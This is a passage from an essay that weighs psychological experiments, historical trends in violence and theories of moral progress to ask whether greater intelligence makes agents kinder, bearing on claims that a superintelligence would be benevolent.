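More intelligent trainees were more likely to send their $5 when they moved first. Sending it was a good investment on average, because second movers who received money sent back $3.73, which was doubled to $7.46, a gain of nearly 50 percent. More intelligent trainees also expected better returns and were more willing to take sensible risks. When Burks and colleagues adjusted for both, the association between intelligence and sending money shrank by about a quarter and was only marginally significant. The remaining association may reflect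 goodwill, or a further effect of foresight that the adjustments missed.

The second mover's choice is a better test because no one responds to it. Each dollar she sends costs her $1 and gives the other person $2, so if she values a dollar for the other person at more than half a dollar for herself, she should send the full $5, whether or not the first mover sent her anything. In effect, each trainee played two dictator games, in which one person decides how much to give and the other has no say. The partner had handed over everything in one game and kept everything in the other.

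Higher scorers gave more in the first case, though the correlation was only 0.09, and less in the second, where it was −0.17. If ability simply made people care more about others, both correlations would be positive.

A defender of the argument could say that the higher-scoring trainees were being fair. When the partner has sent everything, the second mover has $15 and the partner has nothing, and returning the full $5 leaves them with $10 each. When the partner has sent nothing, both already have $5, and a gift would make them unequal. A person who cares about equal shares would do what the higher scorers tended to do. This reading seems reasonable to me, and fairness is a moral quality, but it is stricter than benevolence and depends on how the other person has behaved.

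Trainees with higher scores usually predicted other people's behavior better. But the quarter with the highest scores underestimated how generous other second movers would be to a partner who had sent nothing.

A first mover in the truckers' game can profit from trusting a partner who will see the gift before responding, but trust can't earn anything if both players choose at the same moment, play only once and stay anonymous. Even so, roughly half the players in such games cooperate, which has long puzzled game theorists. *Intelligent people defect more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma game* reports an experiment in which more intelligent players cooperated less. The researchers had predicted this because, they argued, our brains evolved among people who would meet again and find out what we had done. On this account, more intelligent players are more likely to grasp that a laboratory game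 is different. That explanation is speculative and a single experiment is limited evidence, but the result is in the direction we would expect if ability helped people see which choice earned more and had little effect on their concern for others.

### Does thinking longer make people meaner?

People who differ in ability may also differ in other ways, so some experiments instead take similar people and change how much they think. *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (Rand, Greene and Nowak, 2012) reports ten studies in which people who decided faster cooperated more. It concludes that people are cooperative by instinct and that reflection makes them more selfish. If that were right, it would be worse for the optimists than any of the results so far, because a superintelligence would have far more time to reflect than we do.

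One of the ten studies used a game in which four anonymous people could each pay into a common project. The group earns the most if everybody pays, but each player earns the most by paying nothing. Players who were made to decide quickly contributed 8.6 percentage points more than players who were made to wait. Among those who kept to the time limits, the difference was 15.3 points.

Several groups had trouble repeating results like these, so *Registered Replication Report* (2017) combined 21 preregistered replications from many laboratories. Overall, participants under time pressure contributed 0.37 points less than those who had to wait. Among people who kept to the time limits, however, the quick deciders contributed 10.4 points more, which looks like a partial success.

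The time limit probably didn't cause the gap in giving. About two thirds of the people under time pressure failed to answer in time, while only 7.5 percent of the other group failed to wait long enough. Suppose a group of 90 people includes 30 who are naturally quick and contribute 70 percent of their money, and 60 who are slow and contribute 50 percent. Their average is about 57 percent. If time pressure changes nobody's contribution but we exclude the 60 who answer too late, the average rises to 70 percent. Almost everybody in the waiting group manages to wait, so their average stays near 57 percent. The resulting 13-point gap would come from excluding the slow people, not from the time limit changing how much anyone gave.

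Later reviews agree that thinking time makes little difference. In *The Intuitive Cooperation Hypothesis Revisited*, Kvarven, Strømland and colleagues combined 82 experiments, with 29,087 participants, that tried to make people rely on intuition, for example by hurrying them, tiring them out or giving them something else to think about. They found a small positive effect on cooperation overall, but no detectable effect once they excluded six experiments that told people to rely on emotion rather than reason. People given those instructions may well have guessed what the experimenter was hoping to see. The results for altruism are similar. *Altruism, fast and slow?* pooled 22 studies with more than 12,000 people and found an average effect very close to zero.

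Supporters of the original claim reply that cooperating usually benefits people in daily life, so they form a habit of it and fall back on it when they're in a hurry. On this view, people who have played many laboratory games will have learned that selfishness earns more there, so hurrying them should no longer make them more cooperative. The participants in many of these studies were workers on an online platform, and *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?* mentions a survey in which the typical worker had already played about ten games of this kind. In *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas*, Cone and Rand (2014) found that hurrying people made them more cooperative when the instructions described the game as a competition, but not when the instructions used the standard wording.

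These replies might save the hypothesis, but the effect would still be small and fragile. *Rethinking spontaneous giving* even found the opposite effect when it limited the time for reading the instructions as well as for deciding. People under extreme time pressure cooperated less, though they may also have understood the game less well. And if the supporters are right about where the habit comes from, quick generosity is itself a product of cooperation that benefits the person cooperating.

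So the pessimistic claim that thinking makes people less kind has mostly failed. But the experiments don't support the optimistic claim either, since extra thinking left people about as generous as before. It did not noticeably change *w*, the value that a player puts on the other's points. The experiments varied thinking time only by seconds, so they don't show what a person would conclude after ten years of reading about poverty, which is closer to Aaronson's claim about education.

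### What kindness looks like in the same games

Proto and colleagues also sorted some students by Agreeableness, a trait that plainly involves concern for others, using a questionnaire that asked about altruism and trust, among other things. The agreeable groups cooperated about 10 percentage points more in the first round of a game, before anyone had seen what their partner would do. The gap narrowed as the students learned how others played, and it was small in the long run. When the researchers combined all their prisoner's dilemma sessions, Agreeableness predicted more cooperation in the first round, but intelligence did not.

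Intelligence had the opposite pattern, with no difference at the start and a large one by the end. We would expect this if agreeable people arrive with more goodwill and able people are better at finding out what works and keeping to it. Someone who watched only the last ten minutes of a session would have been misled into thinking the intelligent students were much kinder.

The best evidence here that cleverer agents care more is therefore the truckers' small correlation of 0.09, because a second mover who sent money back could expect nothing in return. Taken at face value, it implies that someone four standard deviations above average in ability would give a generous partner about a third of a standard deviation more than the average person would. The correlation of −0.17 likewise implies that this person would give about two thirds of a standard deviation less to a partner who had $5 and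 chose to send none of it. The experiment didn't test how the cleverest trainees would treat someone who had nothing to send, which may be closer to our position with a superintelligence.

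## The historical record: did kindness rise with intelligence?

Aaronson's argument rests mainly on what happened to whole societies over centuries. The psychologist Steven Pinker made the fullest case of this kind in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). He argues that nearly every kind of violence has declined, partly because people have become better at reasoning.

### What changed, and how good the figures are

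These are some of the main improvements, apart from war, with the biggest gap in the evidence for each:

| Trend | Dates and figures | What the figures miss |
|---|---|---|
| Homicide in western Europe | About 40 per 100,000 people a year in the fourteenth century, 1.3 at the end of the twentieth | Places where medieval records don't survive |
| Judicial torture | Prussia ended it by 1754 and France in the 1780s | Torture in secret |
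| Slavery | Britain ended its slave trade in 1807 and slavery in most of its colonies from 1834; the United States followed in 1865 and Brazil in 1888 | Illegal forced labour |
| Women's rights | Women gained the national vote in New Zealand in 1893 and in Switzerland in 1971 | Treatment at home and at work |
| Minorities' rights | The United States banned racial discrimination in employment in 1964; England and Wales partly legalised sex between men in 1967 | How employers and neighbours behave |

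Homicide has the best long-run data, because killings were hard to overlook and courts kept records of them. The rate has fallen about thirtyfold, or about fifteenfold if the medieval estimates are twice the true rate. Better medicine explains some of the fall, since many people now survive stab wounds that would have killed them in 1350. The rate has also risen at times. In the United States it roughly doubled between 1960 and 1980, from about 5 to about 10 per 100,000.

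Pinker also estimates that around 15 percent of people in societies without a state died violently. That is five times the share who died in the twentieth century from war, genocide and man-made famine combined. The 15 percent figure is much less reliable than the homicide series, because it comes from excavated skeletons and anthropologists' counts in surviving groups, and archaeologists dispute how typical these are.

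Laws are only a rough guide to what people do. The International Labour Organization estimated that about 28 million people were in forced labour in 2021, or about one person in 290. That share is almost certainly far smaller than in 1800, although nobody counted the world's slaves and serfs then.

### The moral Flynn effect

The link to intelligence comes from the philosopher James Flynn. In the early 1980s he noticed that the companies selling intelligence tests kept having to reset the scoring, because each generation got more of the same questions right. He found the same rise in every set of scores he could get. By Pinker's figures, an average teenager of today would have scored 130 in 1910, and a typical adult of 1910 would score 70 today, a gap of two standard deviations.

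The gains were largest in abstract reasoning. In one kind of question, people have to say what two things, such as a pound and an inch, have in common, and those used to abstract thinking answer that both are units of measurement. According to Big Think, scores rose even more steeply on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people complete patterns of shapes. Pinker says the increase was not in general intelligence, the heritable factor behind all the different abilities. He thinks the most likely causes are more and better schooling, and jobs and pastimes in which people work with symbols.

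He then suggests that practice in abstract reasoning also made people better at seeing things from somebody else's side. Reason's *Are We Becoming Morally Smarter?* explains that to follow the Golden Rule, you have to imagine yourself as the other person and work out how your action would feel to them. Pinker's examples of people who failed to do this include Theodore Roosevelt, who wrote that he believed nine out of ten Native Americans were better dead, and the young Winston Churchill, who called Indians "a beastly people". Pinker writes that today's children learn that you can't tell whether people are good or bad from the colour of their skin, and find they can accept this by their own standards.

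The final step is that people who can take another person's viewpoint are less willing to hurt that person. Pinker calls this improvement in behavior from better reasoning a "moral Flynn effect". He cautiously described the idea as "not crazy", while the article in Reason endorses it outright.

Roosevelt and Churchill seem to me awkward examples. Both were very able men, and a ten-year-old who now knows better than they did has not out-reasoned them. She was taught a lesson that other people worked out. Pinker would call the lesson guided reasoning, and he may be right, but the difference between her and Churchill is still that she was taught it.

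His argument that reasoning favours peace needs two conditions. Reasoners must care about their own well-being, and they must live among other reasoners who can affect that well-being and understand their arguments. If I tell you that it is bad for you to hurt me, and I can't point to anything special about me, I have to admit that it is bad for me to hurt you. Anyone who argues this way is soon committed to avoiding harm in general. But a plantation owner had little need to argue with his slaves and could ignore what they said with little harm to himself, so the second condition was weakest in the relationship that most needed reform.

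Pinker's evidence for the link between reasoning and peace consists partly of findings that people who reason better commit fewer crimes, cooperate more and are less prejudiced. These differences may owe much to self-control, foresight or a sense of which opinions are respectable. He also says that better educated societies are more receptive to democracy and have fewer civil wars, but civil wars close schools, so some of the causation may run the other way. Finally, he points out that philosophers wrote against slavery, torture and religious persecution before parliaments acted, and that pamphlets and bestsellers spread their arguments. This is good evidence that arguments matter, but it doesn't show that the public had become better at reasoning.

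Another problem is that the effect is small. In surveys, cognitive ability has a correlation of about 0.2 with freedom from prejudice. American IQ scores rose by about 3 points a decade, or 19 points (1.26 standard deviations) between 1958 and 2021. If the relation between individuals also held between generations, attitudes would have improved by 0.2 × 1.26 = 0.25 standard deviations. Over those years, the share of Americans who told Gallup they approved of marriage between black and white people rose from 4 percent to 94 percent. On a bell curve, an improvement of 0.25 standard deviations would have raised it to only about 7 percent.

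A defender can answer that comparisons between individuals miss the effect of persuasion. If a few good reasoners see that a rule is unfair, their argument can spread to millions who would never have thought of it. This answer is probably right, but it means that moral progress came from a society's stock of arguments and its habit of listening to them. Rising individual ability may then have contributed rather little.

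### Timing

Alfred Binet published the first practical intelligence test in 1905. By then slavery was illegal in nearly all of the Americas, Europe had given up judicial torture, and most of the fall in homicide had happened. The criminologist Manuel Eisner, whose estimates Pinker uses, puts the European homicide rate in the eighteenth century at about 3 per 100,000, so about 95 percent of the drop from 40 to 1.3 came before anyone could have measured a gain in test scores.

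Pinker could say that the tests measured only the end of a much longer rise in reasoning ability. He thinks people began to cultivate their reason when literacy, cities and long-distance travel appeared, and literacy did spread in Europe before the great reforms. But there are no test scores from those centuries to check this, and learning to read gives people access to others' arguments as well as practice in abstract thinking.

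The reforms that overlap with the measured gains are those of the last sixty years or so, in the treatment of women, gay people and ethnic minorities. But the American homicide rate doubled between 1960 and 1980, while scores were still rising. Other causes, such as the unusually large number of young men in the population, could have hidden a benefit from better reasoning, but the record from those years does not support the theory.

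If rising scores made people kinder, falling scores should make them less kind, and scores have fallen in several countries. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2019), in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling*, report that the average among Norwegian conscripts began to decline with men born after 1975. *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018) gives the full data, which cover men born between 1962 and 1991 and show both the rise and the fall among brothers. If scores had fallen because less able parents were having more children, brothers would not show the decline. So something in their surroundings changed, such as schools or the way young people spend their time.

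These researchers measured scores, not kindness, so we can't tell from their work whether Norwegians born in 1990 care less about other people than those born in 1975. Norway's laws show no sign of such a decline. The country legalized same-sex marriage in 2009, when the oldest of the lower-scoring men were in their early thirties. This is weak evidence, since older people with higher scores also voted for the politicians who passed the law.

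If IQ scores fell by 5 points, a third of a standard deviation, and their correlation with kindness were 0.2, kindness would fall by about 0.07 standard deviations, which ordinary surveys would struggle to detect. Norway is therefore a serious test only of the strong version of the theory, in which better reasoning drove most of the moral change and a loss of reasoning should undo a good deal of it. A defender of that version can reply that a society doesn't forget a moral argument once it has accepted it. Perhaps so, but that would mean moral arguments can persist without the ability that supposedly produced them.

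Countries' values have also been moving apart. The World Values Survey asked 406,185 people in 76 countries about morality, family and politics between 1981 and 2022, and average answers diverged on 27 of 40 values. The spread between countries in how justifiable people consider homosexuality grew by 141 percent. When the survey first reached Australia and Pakistan, 39 percent of Australians and 32 percent of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the latest surveys, 18 percent of Australians and 49 percent of Pakistanis did. Most of the divergence is between rich Western countries and everyone else.

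Researchers have also recorded rising test scores outside the West, for example in Kenya and South Korea. If better reasoning led people everywhere to the same moral conclusions, we would expect their answers to converge. The survey is an imperfect test of kindness, because a strict father can be a loving one, and views on divorce or euthanasia don't measure concern for others. But the divergence does count against the idea that modern people are all moving towards one set of values at different speeds. Many seem not to have moved, and on some questions a few have moved the other way.

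### Has war declined?

Since 1945 there have been few large wars between countries and none on the scale of the two world wars. Historians call this the "long peace". Statisticians disagree about whether it reflects a real change or just chance.

A few enormous wars account for most of the deaths, which makes trends hard to judge. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, analysed 95 wars between countries that began from 1823 to 2003. Above about 7,000 deaths, their sizes fit a power law, in which the probability of a war with *x* battle deaths is proportional to *x* raised to the power −1.53. A war's chance of passing ten times a given size is therefore 10 to the power −0.53, or about 30 percent. So of 100 wars that each kill at least 10,000 soldiers, about 30 will kill at least 100,000, about 9 at least a million and 2 or 3 at least ten million. Because the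 largest wars are so rare, decades can pass without one even if the underlying risk of war has not changed.

Clauset, a computer scientist, tested whether that could explain the long peace. He counted a war as large if it was in the top quarter by battle deaths, which meant at least 26,625. Nineteen such wars began between 1823 and 1939, one every 6.2 years on average, and only five between 1940 and 2003, one every 12.8 years. He then kept each war's starting year but gave the war a size drawn at random from the real list, and repeated this many times. A stretch at least as long and as quiet as the long peace appeared in 62 percent of these simulated histories.

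That 62 percent is the chance of finding a quiet stretch *somewhere* in 181 years. If you have a reason to look at the years after 1940 in particular, the chance is lower. Twenty-four large wars in 181 years average about 8.5 per 64 years, and if the rate were constant, a given 64-year period would have five or fewer about 15 percent of the time. By this rough calculation the long peace looks mildly surprising, but it is far from proof that the rate of large wars fell.

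Clauset also estimated that if large wars continue at the slow post-war rate, the pattern will take about another hundred years to become statistically distinguishable from chance. His test therefore can't yet confirm that the rate of large wars has halved, or rule it out. His original paper, Clauset (2018), *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, claimed in its summary line that the likelihood of a large war "has not changed over 200 years", which is stronger than such a test can support.

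In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) reached a similar conclusion from a much longer record. They collected 565 conflicts since the year 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people, including civil wars and the mass killings under Stalin and Mao. They found no trend in the number of large conflicts over the last 500 years, where the data are more reliable. They also calculated that the true average death toll is at least one and a half times the recorded average, because most of the worst wars that could happen haven't happened yet.

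Cirillo and Taleb disagree with Pinker partly about whether to scale deaths by world population. By their middle estimates, the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China killed 13 million people and the Second World War killed 73 million. But the world had only about 240 million people in the eighth century, against 2.3 billion in the 1940s. Scaled to the population of 2015, the tolls become about 390 million for the rebellion and 230 million for the Second World War, which makes the rebellion worse. Cirillo and Taleb warn that the figure for An Lushan could be ten times too high, in which case its scaled toll would be 39 million. They also quote the objection that a death is no less bad because the world has more people in it.

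Scaling war deaths by world population makes sense for estimating how likely a person was to die in a war, but not for adding up the harm. For the argument about kindness, scaling seems doubtful. As Clauset points out, it assumes that doubling the population of Canada would make a war in Yemen proportionally bloodier. If governments start wars, the number of governments and what they are willing to do may matter more than the number of people alive.

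Other statisticians have looked for when the pattern of war changed, instead of asking whether chance alone could explain the record. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, studied 95 wars between countries from 1816 to 2007 and concluded that their sizes had probably not followed one constant pattern. The most likely date for a change was 1950, apparently for the better. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths*, did not fix the number of changes in advance. They found several, in the early to middle nineteenth century, around the world wars and near the end of the Cold War, whether or not they scaled deaths by population. A University of York press release describes the last change as an improvement, perhaps thanks to the United Nations and more cooperation between countries.

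These results are compatible with Clauset's finding that an unchanging process could have produced the record, though they show that a changing process describes it better. But there is no agreed turning point, and war became deadlier before it became less deadly, while rising intelligence would lead us to expect steady improvement.

The years since those papers have been violent. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict trends*, counts 65 active conflicts involving states in 2025, the most since 1946. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) puts the year's deaths at 245,000, up from 188,000 in 2024, making 2025 the third deadliest year since 1989 (Rustad's paper gives more than 255,000). The total includes about 76,500 people killed in attacks on civilians, more than five times as many as the year before, according to Gunnarsson (2026) in *UCDP*, a news release from Uppsala University, which collects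 the data. Much of that increase came from the massacre in the Sudanese city of El Fasher.

The 245,000 deaths in 2025 amount to about 3 per 100,000 people, compared with roughly 500 per 100,000 a year in the Second World War. That toll doesn't end the long peace, but it does weaken Pinker's cautious hope that war of every kind had been declining since the end of the Cold War.

### Who has left the circle

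Another objection to the claim that the moral circle has grown is that people count only the additions. *The Narrowing Circle*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, lists beings that used to matter and no longer do. The ancient Greeks gave their gods food, treasure and a say in affairs of state. Families fed their dead and kept land because their ancestors were buried there, whereas people now sell such land and display the remains in museums. Branwen argues that the expanding circle "assumes its conclusion", since we praise every inclusion and explain away every exclusion by saying the excluded beings don't exist.

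The explanation is sometimes good. If there is no Zeus, nobody suffers when we stop sacrificing oxen to him, and the oxen are better off. But the essay draws on a remark of C. S. Lewis that makes the explanation awkward for the optimists. Lewis wrote that we stopped executing witches because we stopped believing in them, and that you wouldn't call a man humane for putting away his mousetraps once he believed he had no mice. Pinker himself lists debunking such beliefs as one of the main ways reason reduces violence. This is a real benefit of knowledge, but it doesn't require anyone to care more. A machine that has its facts right from the start already has this benefit, and it still might not care about anyone.

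Some of the essay's cases involve people who certainly exist, such as prisoners. The American Justice Department estimated that 216,000 people were sexually abused in prisons and jails in 2008. Earlier official counts had confirmed fewer than a thousand cases. At least 50,000 men were in solitary confinement on any given day. The essay questions whether this is much better than the measured floggings of earlier centuries. It also describes judicial torture as coming and going. Parts of northern Europe used little of it before the Romans arrived and more under Roman rule, gave it up afterwards, and resumed it when medieval states revived Roman law. China went through even more cycles. If so, the abolitions of the eighteenth century may not be permanent, and the American waterboarding of prisoners after 2001 is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

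Abortion is harder to use as evidence for either side, because whether it counts against moral progress depends on whether a fetus has the moral standing of a child. Anyone who thinks it does will count millions of killings a year, enough to outweigh centuries of progress.

Cases like this support McCluskey's charge that we grade the past by our own standards. But the charge is much weaker against the declines in murder, torture and slavery. A peasant in 1350 didn't want a neighbour to stab him, and slaves ran away in every century, so these declines were improvements by the victims' own standards.

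Ruiz (2026), in *Beyond the Expanding Circle*, distinguishes the circle's width, which is how many beings are inside it, from its depth, which is how much each of them counts. Two societies could include the same beings and treat them very differently. Women in earlier centuries were rarely outside the circle entirely, but they counted for less, so most of the progress made by feminism was in depth.

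### Farmed animals

Moral concern has widened to include animals. Many countries punish cruelty to them, and the European Union banned the barest kind of battery cage for hens from 2012. But the record on the depth of that concern is very bad. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization estimates that people slaughtered about 8 billion land animals for meat in 1961 and now slaughter more than 80 billion a year, roughly 75 billion of them chickens. The number slaughtered each year for each person alive rose from fewer than three to about ten, not counting fish. Most of the chickens spend their few weeks of life in crowded sheds.

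This happened while scientists were learning more about animals' minds. In 2012 a group of neuroscientists declared in Cambridge that mammals and birds have the brain structures that generate consciousness. In 2024 a larger group of scientists and philosophers declared that there is strong scientific support for conscious experience in both. The people of these decades were the most intelligent in history, measured by knowledge and test scores, and they confined more animals than anyone before them.

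How much this matters depends on how much a chicken counts, and the numbers are so large that even a very small weight can change the answer. If the whole world still had medieval Europe's homicide rate of 40 per 100,000 instead of today's rate of roughly 6, about 2.8 million more people would be murdered each year. People now slaughter about 72 billion more animals a year than in 1961. If raising and killing an animal in this way is even 1/26,000 as bad as murdering a person, the growth of animal farming has done more harm than the decline in murder has prevented. Someone who gives chickens no weight won't be persuaded, but few people who have thought about the question seem willing to give them none.

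The defender's best reply is that moral progress is slow and that things often get worse first. Quakers in Pennsylvania signed a protest against slavery in 1688, but the Atlantic slave trade kept growing until the 1780s. An observer in 1780 could have said correctly that knowledge and cruelty were rising together, yet Britain banned the trade in 1807. Factory farming may follow the same course. But that forecast depends on the trend the defender is trying to prove, so it cannot be evidence for the trend.

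McCluskey gives a reason to doubt the parallel in a post on Bayesian Investor. He writes that most people already seem to be aware of the ethical case against factory-farmed chicken, and that what they do about it depends mostly on cost. If meat grown without animals becomes cheaper than chicken, factory farming of chickens could end within a generation without anybody having become kinder.

Pinker's account of how reason leads to peace also gives little hope for chickens, because it applies to reasoners who can harm one another and follow one another's arguments, and chickens can do neither. The trend for farmed animals is the closest of the long-run trends to the superintelligence case, since it shows how a more intelligent species treats a less intelligent one that cannot bargain with it.

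## Rival explanations of moral progress

The declines in murder, torture and slavery support a forecast about machines only if their causes would also operate in a machine. If better reasoning ended the slave trade, we might expect a superintelligence, which would reason better than anyone, to treat others well. If the declines came mainly from police forces or rising incomes, they are much weaker evidence of how a superintelligence would behave. Historians and philosophers have proposed causes of both kinds, and many think several worked together.

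### The escalator of reason

The philosopher Peter Singer offers the explanation that would help the argument most. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), he compares beginning to reason with stepping onto "an escalator that leads upward and out of sight". Once we are on it, we don't decide how far we travel.

His example is a woman in a tribe who says she may take the nuts other people gather but nobody may take hers. If somebody asks why the two cases are different, she can't answer that it suits her, because that gives nobody else a reason to agree. She has to offer a reason the whole group could accept, perhaps that great warriors deserve a bigger share. This may be convenient for her, but the rule entitles every equally good warrior to the same share, and it will entitle her to fewer nuts when her fighting skills fade.

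For most of history, Singer thinks, people reasoned like this only within their society's customs, much as English judges reason from past cases. Sooner or later someone like Socrates, who knows that other societies have different customs, asks what justifies the customs themselves. When such a person appears is a matter of chance, but Singer holds that long-run progress isn't, because people who reason keep questioning arbitrary limits. People who accept that their own interests count no more than a neighbour's can go on to ask why members of their group should count for more than outsiders, and they will struggle to find an answer.

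In the story, the pressure comes from other people rather than from reasoning itself, so it need not act on every mind that reasons. The woman gives a reason because the others demand one and she wants their assent. Singer says he is asking which morality a group would choose by reasoning together, which he distinguishes from what it is rational for one individual to do. A superintelligence that could take the nuts without anybody's assent would be in the individual's position. The rule also has to satisfy only the people whose assent matters. Singer notes that customs can be impartial in form and still oppress women or the poor, who often accept their treatment as proper.

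Consistency can extend concern from the group to outsiders, but it doesn't create that concern. In *Moral Teleology* (2023), a book about what drives moral progress, the philosopher Hanno Sauer retells the story of Jan Baalsrud, a Norwegian resistance fighter who sought refuge from the Nazis in a village. A mother there took him in because she saw no essential difference between him and her son Marius, whom she already loved. Sauer borrows a comparison from another philosopher, Guy Kahane, that if there is no relevant difference between your lawn and mine, I still don't know whether to mow both or neither. Similarly, a machine that cared about nobody could treat all of us alike and still be consistent.

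Logic didn't even require the mother to treat the two young men alike. As the philosopher Michael Huemer points out, someone who thinks belonging to the same tribe matters morally isn't contradicting herself. But Huemer believes this view is mistaken and that humans have some ability to see this.

### Seeing moral truths more clearly

Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, observes that attitudes to war, slavery, torture, women's suffrage and empire have all moved towards liberalism over several centuries. He uses the word for a broad outlook that treats people as moral equals and opposes gratuitous violence and coercion. By his count, no country was a real democracy in 1800, and about half are now. He thinks the best explanation is that liberalism is correct and that people have gradually been discovering this, as they discovered the age of the Earth.

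In Huemer's account, moral progress can come from people who are only slightly less biased than the rest of their society. In any generation, a few such people notice some of its errors. They can't get far from the prevailing view, so they propose a small correction. John Locke argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists, and later reformers extended toleration to them. Huemer expects reformers to win more often than they lose because they argue better and tend to be more intelligent and reflective, which puts them in influential jobs.

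Huemer's account gives intelligence a definite role in moral progress, but he cites no measurements, and the available ones offer only modest support. The correlation between cognitive ability and freedom from prejudice is about 0.2, and Wodtke's more able respondents endorsed equality more readily than they supported policies that would produce it.

Huemer claims that the injustice of slavery made its abolition predictable, not that it physically caused it. The prediction relies on two regularities: human moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, so people would probably come to see slavery as seriously unjust, and "human beings tend to abolish practices that are generally regarded as seriously unjust". The second regularity is about human motivation. A superintelligence's moral beliefs might become more accurate than ours, but Huemer gives no reason to think that it would abolish practices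 it regarded as seriously unjust, and an amoralist wouldn't.

Huemer's evidence of convergence is also weaker than it looks, because countries didn't reach their conclusions separately. Brazil banned slave imports in 1850 after British warships had seized slave ships in its harbours. Huemer says that if economic change ended slavery, it would be a remarkable coincidence that other trends were spreading democracy and women's suffrage at about the same time, but a single cause other than moral truth could lie behind all three. In *Explaining historical moral convergence*, Hopster (2019) replies to Huemer that the history fits better with there being no independent moral truths.

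### Safety and wealth

Rising prosperity is the obvious candidate for a common cause. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel argue that people who are poor and insecure put survival first and tend to value obedience. As incomes and education rise, people can give more weight to freedom and self-expression, and they demand rights from their rulers. In Welzel's version, which Sauer summarises, societies pass from a "suffering" stage through a "struggling" one to a "thriving" one, provided that resources, values and institutions happen to reinforce one another.

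The evidence that wealth makes people more tolerant comes from decades of surveys, in which people in richer countries generally give more tolerant answers. But rich countries differ from poor ones in many other ways, and tolerance may help countries grow rich. There are also exceptions. Qatar is one of the richest countries in the world per person, and women there still need a male guardian's permission to marry. Pakistan has grown richer since the World Values Survey was first conducted there, yet more Pakistanis now name obedience as an important quality in a child.

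In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, the philosophers Buchanan and Powell explain how safety could affect morality through biology. Some species of water flea grow spines and a helmet if they detect chemical traces of predators while they are developing. This armour slows the flea down and uses energy, so growing it is an advantage only in dangerous water. Buchanan and Powell suggest that hostility to outsiders is similar, because it protects a group against raids and infection but deprives it of trade, marriages and alliances. Evolution may therefore have given us a moral psychology that becomes more or less exclusive depending on the signs of threat around us as we grow up.

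This answers one of Huemer's objections, which was that he could see no reason why natural selection would favour a disposition to be liberal in good times and illiberal in bad ones. The harm of losing allies and trading partners is one such reason. Buchanan and Powell call an inclusive morality a "luxury good", meaning that it will be widespread and stable only where people have escaped the harsh conditions of our evolutionary past. They add that the gains can erode if those conditions return, or if people wrongly come to believe that they have. Germany fits this well. The Nazis won 2.6 percent of the vote in 1928 and 37 percent in July 1932, when about six million Germans were out of work. But Americans elected Franklin Roosevelt when unemployment in the United States was about as bad.

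Chimpanzees compete for scattered food and often kill members of neighbouring groups, while bonobos have plentiful food and are fairly peaceful. Buchanan and Powell report evidence that bonobos became gentler through natural selection after the two species separated. The physical signs of this process, which also appear in domesticated animals, include smaller teeth and a smaller braincase. Although skull size is a poor measure of intelligence, this evidence makes it hard to argue that bonobos became kinder by becoming cleverer.

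Huemer also objects that aristocrats were the safest and richest people in earlier societies and did most of the oppressing. One reply is that they were rich but not safe. In Jamaica, enslaved people outnumbered whites by about ten to one, and planters lived in fear of revolt. This reply doesn't apply to every comfortable tyrant, but Buchanan and Powell claim only that good conditions are necessary for inclusive morality, not that they are sufficient. In *Butchering Benevolence*, Sauer (2019) objects that the theory concedes too much, because if people become inclusive only in good times, they will fail to be inclusive when it matters most.

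Buchanan and Powell also warn that groups can live in peace without caring about each other. They think that for most of prehistory and history, strategic self-interest would have governed how people treated outsiders. Their theory therefore explains why hostility falls when threats disappear, but only partly explains why concern should replace it.

### Trade, the state and the family

Some explanations start from self-interest. Montesquieu wrote in 1748 that wherever there is commerce, manners are gentle. Merchants have a reason to be gentle, since those who rob their customers soon lose them. The best evidence comes from experiments in fifteen societies, ranging from hunter-gatherers to an American town, which the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleagues reported in 2010. People who bought more of their food in markets shared more money with anonymous strangers, who couldn't reward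 them for it. This suggests that habits formed in trade can persist without the incentive. But commerce only gives people a reason to be decent to those they trade with. In the Atlantic slave trade, merchants who dealt honestly with one another bought and sold people.

The sociologist Norbert Elias attributed the decline of violence mainly to the growth of the state. In *The Civilizing Process* (1939), he argued that medieval lords settled quarrels by fighting because nobody could stop them. As kings took control of taxation and armed force, nobles had to get ahead at court, where a bad temper could ruin them. Self-control became a habit and spread to the rest of society. This fits the homicide figures, since killing became much rarer over the centuries in which European states grew stronger. But parts of Italy had sophisticated governments and remained violent for a long time. A state with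 a monopoly on force can also kill on a large scale, as Nazi Germany did.

Henrich's own theory, in *The WEIRDest People in the World* (2020), starts with the Western Church's ban on marriage between relatives, which the Church began to impose around the fourth century and had extended to sixth cousins by the eleventh. Clans that had held together through such marriages broke up. People had to find partners and protectors in towns, guilds and monasteries, and they learned to apply the same rules to strangers as to kin. Blood donation, which helps strangers, has been lower in Italian provinces where cousin marriage remained more common in the twentieth century. This evidence is suggestive at most, because the provinces also differ in wealth and history. The theory also has trouble explaining the timing of moral progress, because the countries that ran the Atlantic slave trade had lived under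 the Church's marriage rules for centuries.

### Energy and values

The historian Ian Morris attributes changes in moral values to how societies get their energy. Sauer describes the theory's three systems of values. Foragers value equality and tolerate a fair amount of violence. Farmers accept hierarchy and tolerate less violence. People who burn fossil fuels value most kinds of equality again and tolerate very little violence. The theory is attractive partly because it explains similarities between places that had no contact. Ancient Egypt, China and the Aztec empire all lived by farming, and all had kings, nobles and forced labour.

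Fossil fuels did not make people kinder right away. Coal might have made slavery unnecessary in the long run, but for two generations it made slavery more profitable. The steam-powered mills of Lancashire spun cotton that slaves had picked, and the number of people enslaved in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly four million in 1860.

If Morris is right that equality spread because industrial economies needed educated workers and paying customers, it could lose that support once superintelligent machines do the work. Sauer notes that one combination of values, high inequality with high violence, has not yet prevailed, and he wonders whether the end of fossil fuels could bring it about. He thinks well-designed institutions could prevent this.

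### Resistance, and a weak ruler

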